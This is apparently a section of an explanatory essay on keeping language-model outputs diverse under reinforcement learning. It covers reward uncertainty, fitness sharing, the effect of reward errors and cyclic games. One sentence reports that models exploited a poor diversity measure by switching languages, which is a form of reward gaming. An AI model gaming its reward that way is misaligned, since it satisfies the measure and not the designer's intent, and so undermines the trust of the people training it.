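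### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

A set needs variety only if its members are useful for different things. The forum post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* describes a person and a clone who wake in identical rooms and must each choose vaccine A or B. They want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works. If the first takes A, the second should take B, so the value of each choice depends on the other.

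The post provides a third button that gives them different vaccines. Suppose the button is missing, exactly one of the two vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be the one. If both people choose A, their chance of success is 50%. If each tosses a coin to choose, the chance is 75%, because half the time they choose different vaccines and are certain to succeed.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) base a training method on this kind of reasoning in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that diversity is the rational response to not knowing the reward, for example because a request is ambiguous or a reward model is unreliable. Their method replaces the single reward with several possible reward functions, each with a probability. It draws $n$ answers, takes the best score under each reward function, and averages these scores.

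Preventing collapse requires both several possible rewards and more than one draw. If there is a single known reward, a policy can repeat the best answer, as it can under pass@k. If there is only one draw, the possible rewards average into a single fixed reward, and the collapse argument applies.

Suppose each possible reward function gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. If reward function $i$ has probability $\alpha_i$, the objective is

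$$F(p) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(1 - (1-p_i)^n\big)$$

With two equally likely reward functions and two draws, this is $\tfrac12 + p(1-p)$, the chance of success in the vaccine example. The payoff to answer $i$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to $p_i$, $\alpha_i\,n\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which falls as the answer becomes more common. Uncertainty and repeated draws together therefore make the payoff frequency-dependent without a separate bonus for diversity. With two draws, the payoff is $2\alpha_i(1-p_i)$, so the probabilities determine the strength of the crowding penalty.

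GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy for any probabilities. If three reward functions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their formula gives these shares:

| Number of draws | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

The shares depend on the number of draws as well as on the uncertainty. With two draws, covering the least likely of the three possibilities isn't worth reducing the chances of satisfying the others, but with 20 draws, all three can be covered.

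The first row seriously limits the argument. Suppose 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and each user sees one answer. Always giving A satisfies 60% of users, while giving A at random 60% of the time satisfies only 52%. If each user sees two independent draws, the random policy satisfies 76%. For users who see a single answer, the case for a random mixture has to rest on fairness or some value other than the number of satisfied users.

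In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model with two opposite reward functions. One favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured numbers with the opposite parity. The two rewards averaged to zero, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with the new method it learned to produce both kinds of answer. In another, four reward functions each required correct mathematical solutions of a different length. Training with the new method led to solutions of all four lengths and was as accurate as ordinary training, which led mostly to solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters.

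They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. In all three settings, the new method coped better with the judges' errors than ordinary training did. The theory only partly explains this. If three judges are right and the other five favour five different wrong answers, the right answer has the highest average reward, so an ideal learner would always give it under ordinary training, but only 69% of the time under the new objective with two draws. The new method's advantage in that setting probably came from the course of training rather than a better optimum.

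### What the designer still decides

Uncertainty about the reward can replace an arbitrary diversity weight, but the designer must then supply the possible reward functions and their probabilities. If the designer omits the reward function that favours a particular answer, producing that answer does not improve the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like methods that need a measure of diversity, needs more information than a single reward.

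The designer of a diversity measure decides which outcomes count as the same kind. Counting each wording separately favours answers with many wordings, as it did under MARA. If two different answers are put in one niche, the reward no longer keeps one from displacing the other. Models can also exploit a poor measure, as they did by switching languages.

How a reward combines variety with quality can also cause errors. Hamid and colleagues multiply the average reward of a set by its diversity and leave the choice of diversity measure open. Suppose the set is a pair, only answer A is correct, and the measure is 1 for two different answers and 0 for two identical ones. A policy that always gives A scores 0. If it gives A with probability $q$ and a worthless answer otherwise, it scores $q(1-q)$, so the highest-scoring policy is wrong half the time. If diversity is instead the number of different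 answers divided by two, always giving A is optimal.

The designer also decides how steeply the payoff falls. In the running example, squaring the rewards before sharing them cuts the third outcome's share from 20% to 11%, and the outcomes themselves don't determine which figure is right.

Mistakes about quality have different effects under different rewards. Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1. The table shows how much of the final distribution goes to useless answers if the reward function overrates fifty of them slightly, or one of them badly:

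| Reward | Fifty useless answers scored 0.1 | One useless answer scored 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 0% | 100% |
| Entropy bonus, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.3% | 58% |
| Fitness sharing | 71% | 35% |

When optimising a fixed reward, small errors at the bottom of the scale do not affect the result, but a single error at the top can ruin it. Fitness sharing limits the damage from an error at the top, but gives every overrated answer a share of the population. It therefore suits problems with a reliable test for worthless answers, such as a proof checker, better than open-ended questions with millions of mediocre answers.

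### Cycles

Rock-paper-scissors fits neither description. It has no potential function, so its rewards don't come from an objective over distributions. The designer therefore can't have moved the scalar to distributions or replaced a linear objective with a curved one.

Cycles violate a different axiom of expected utility theory, which requires preferences to be transitive. Someone who prefers a coin toss to either of its results violates the independence axiom but can still rank all distributions from best to worst. The majority preferences in a Condorcet cycle allow no such ranking.

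The equivalence that Çelikok and colleagues use covers only games whose rewards are the slopes of one function, so it doesn't help a designer who wants to stabilise a cycle. The designer must study how the population shares change over time instead of looking for the maximum of an objective.
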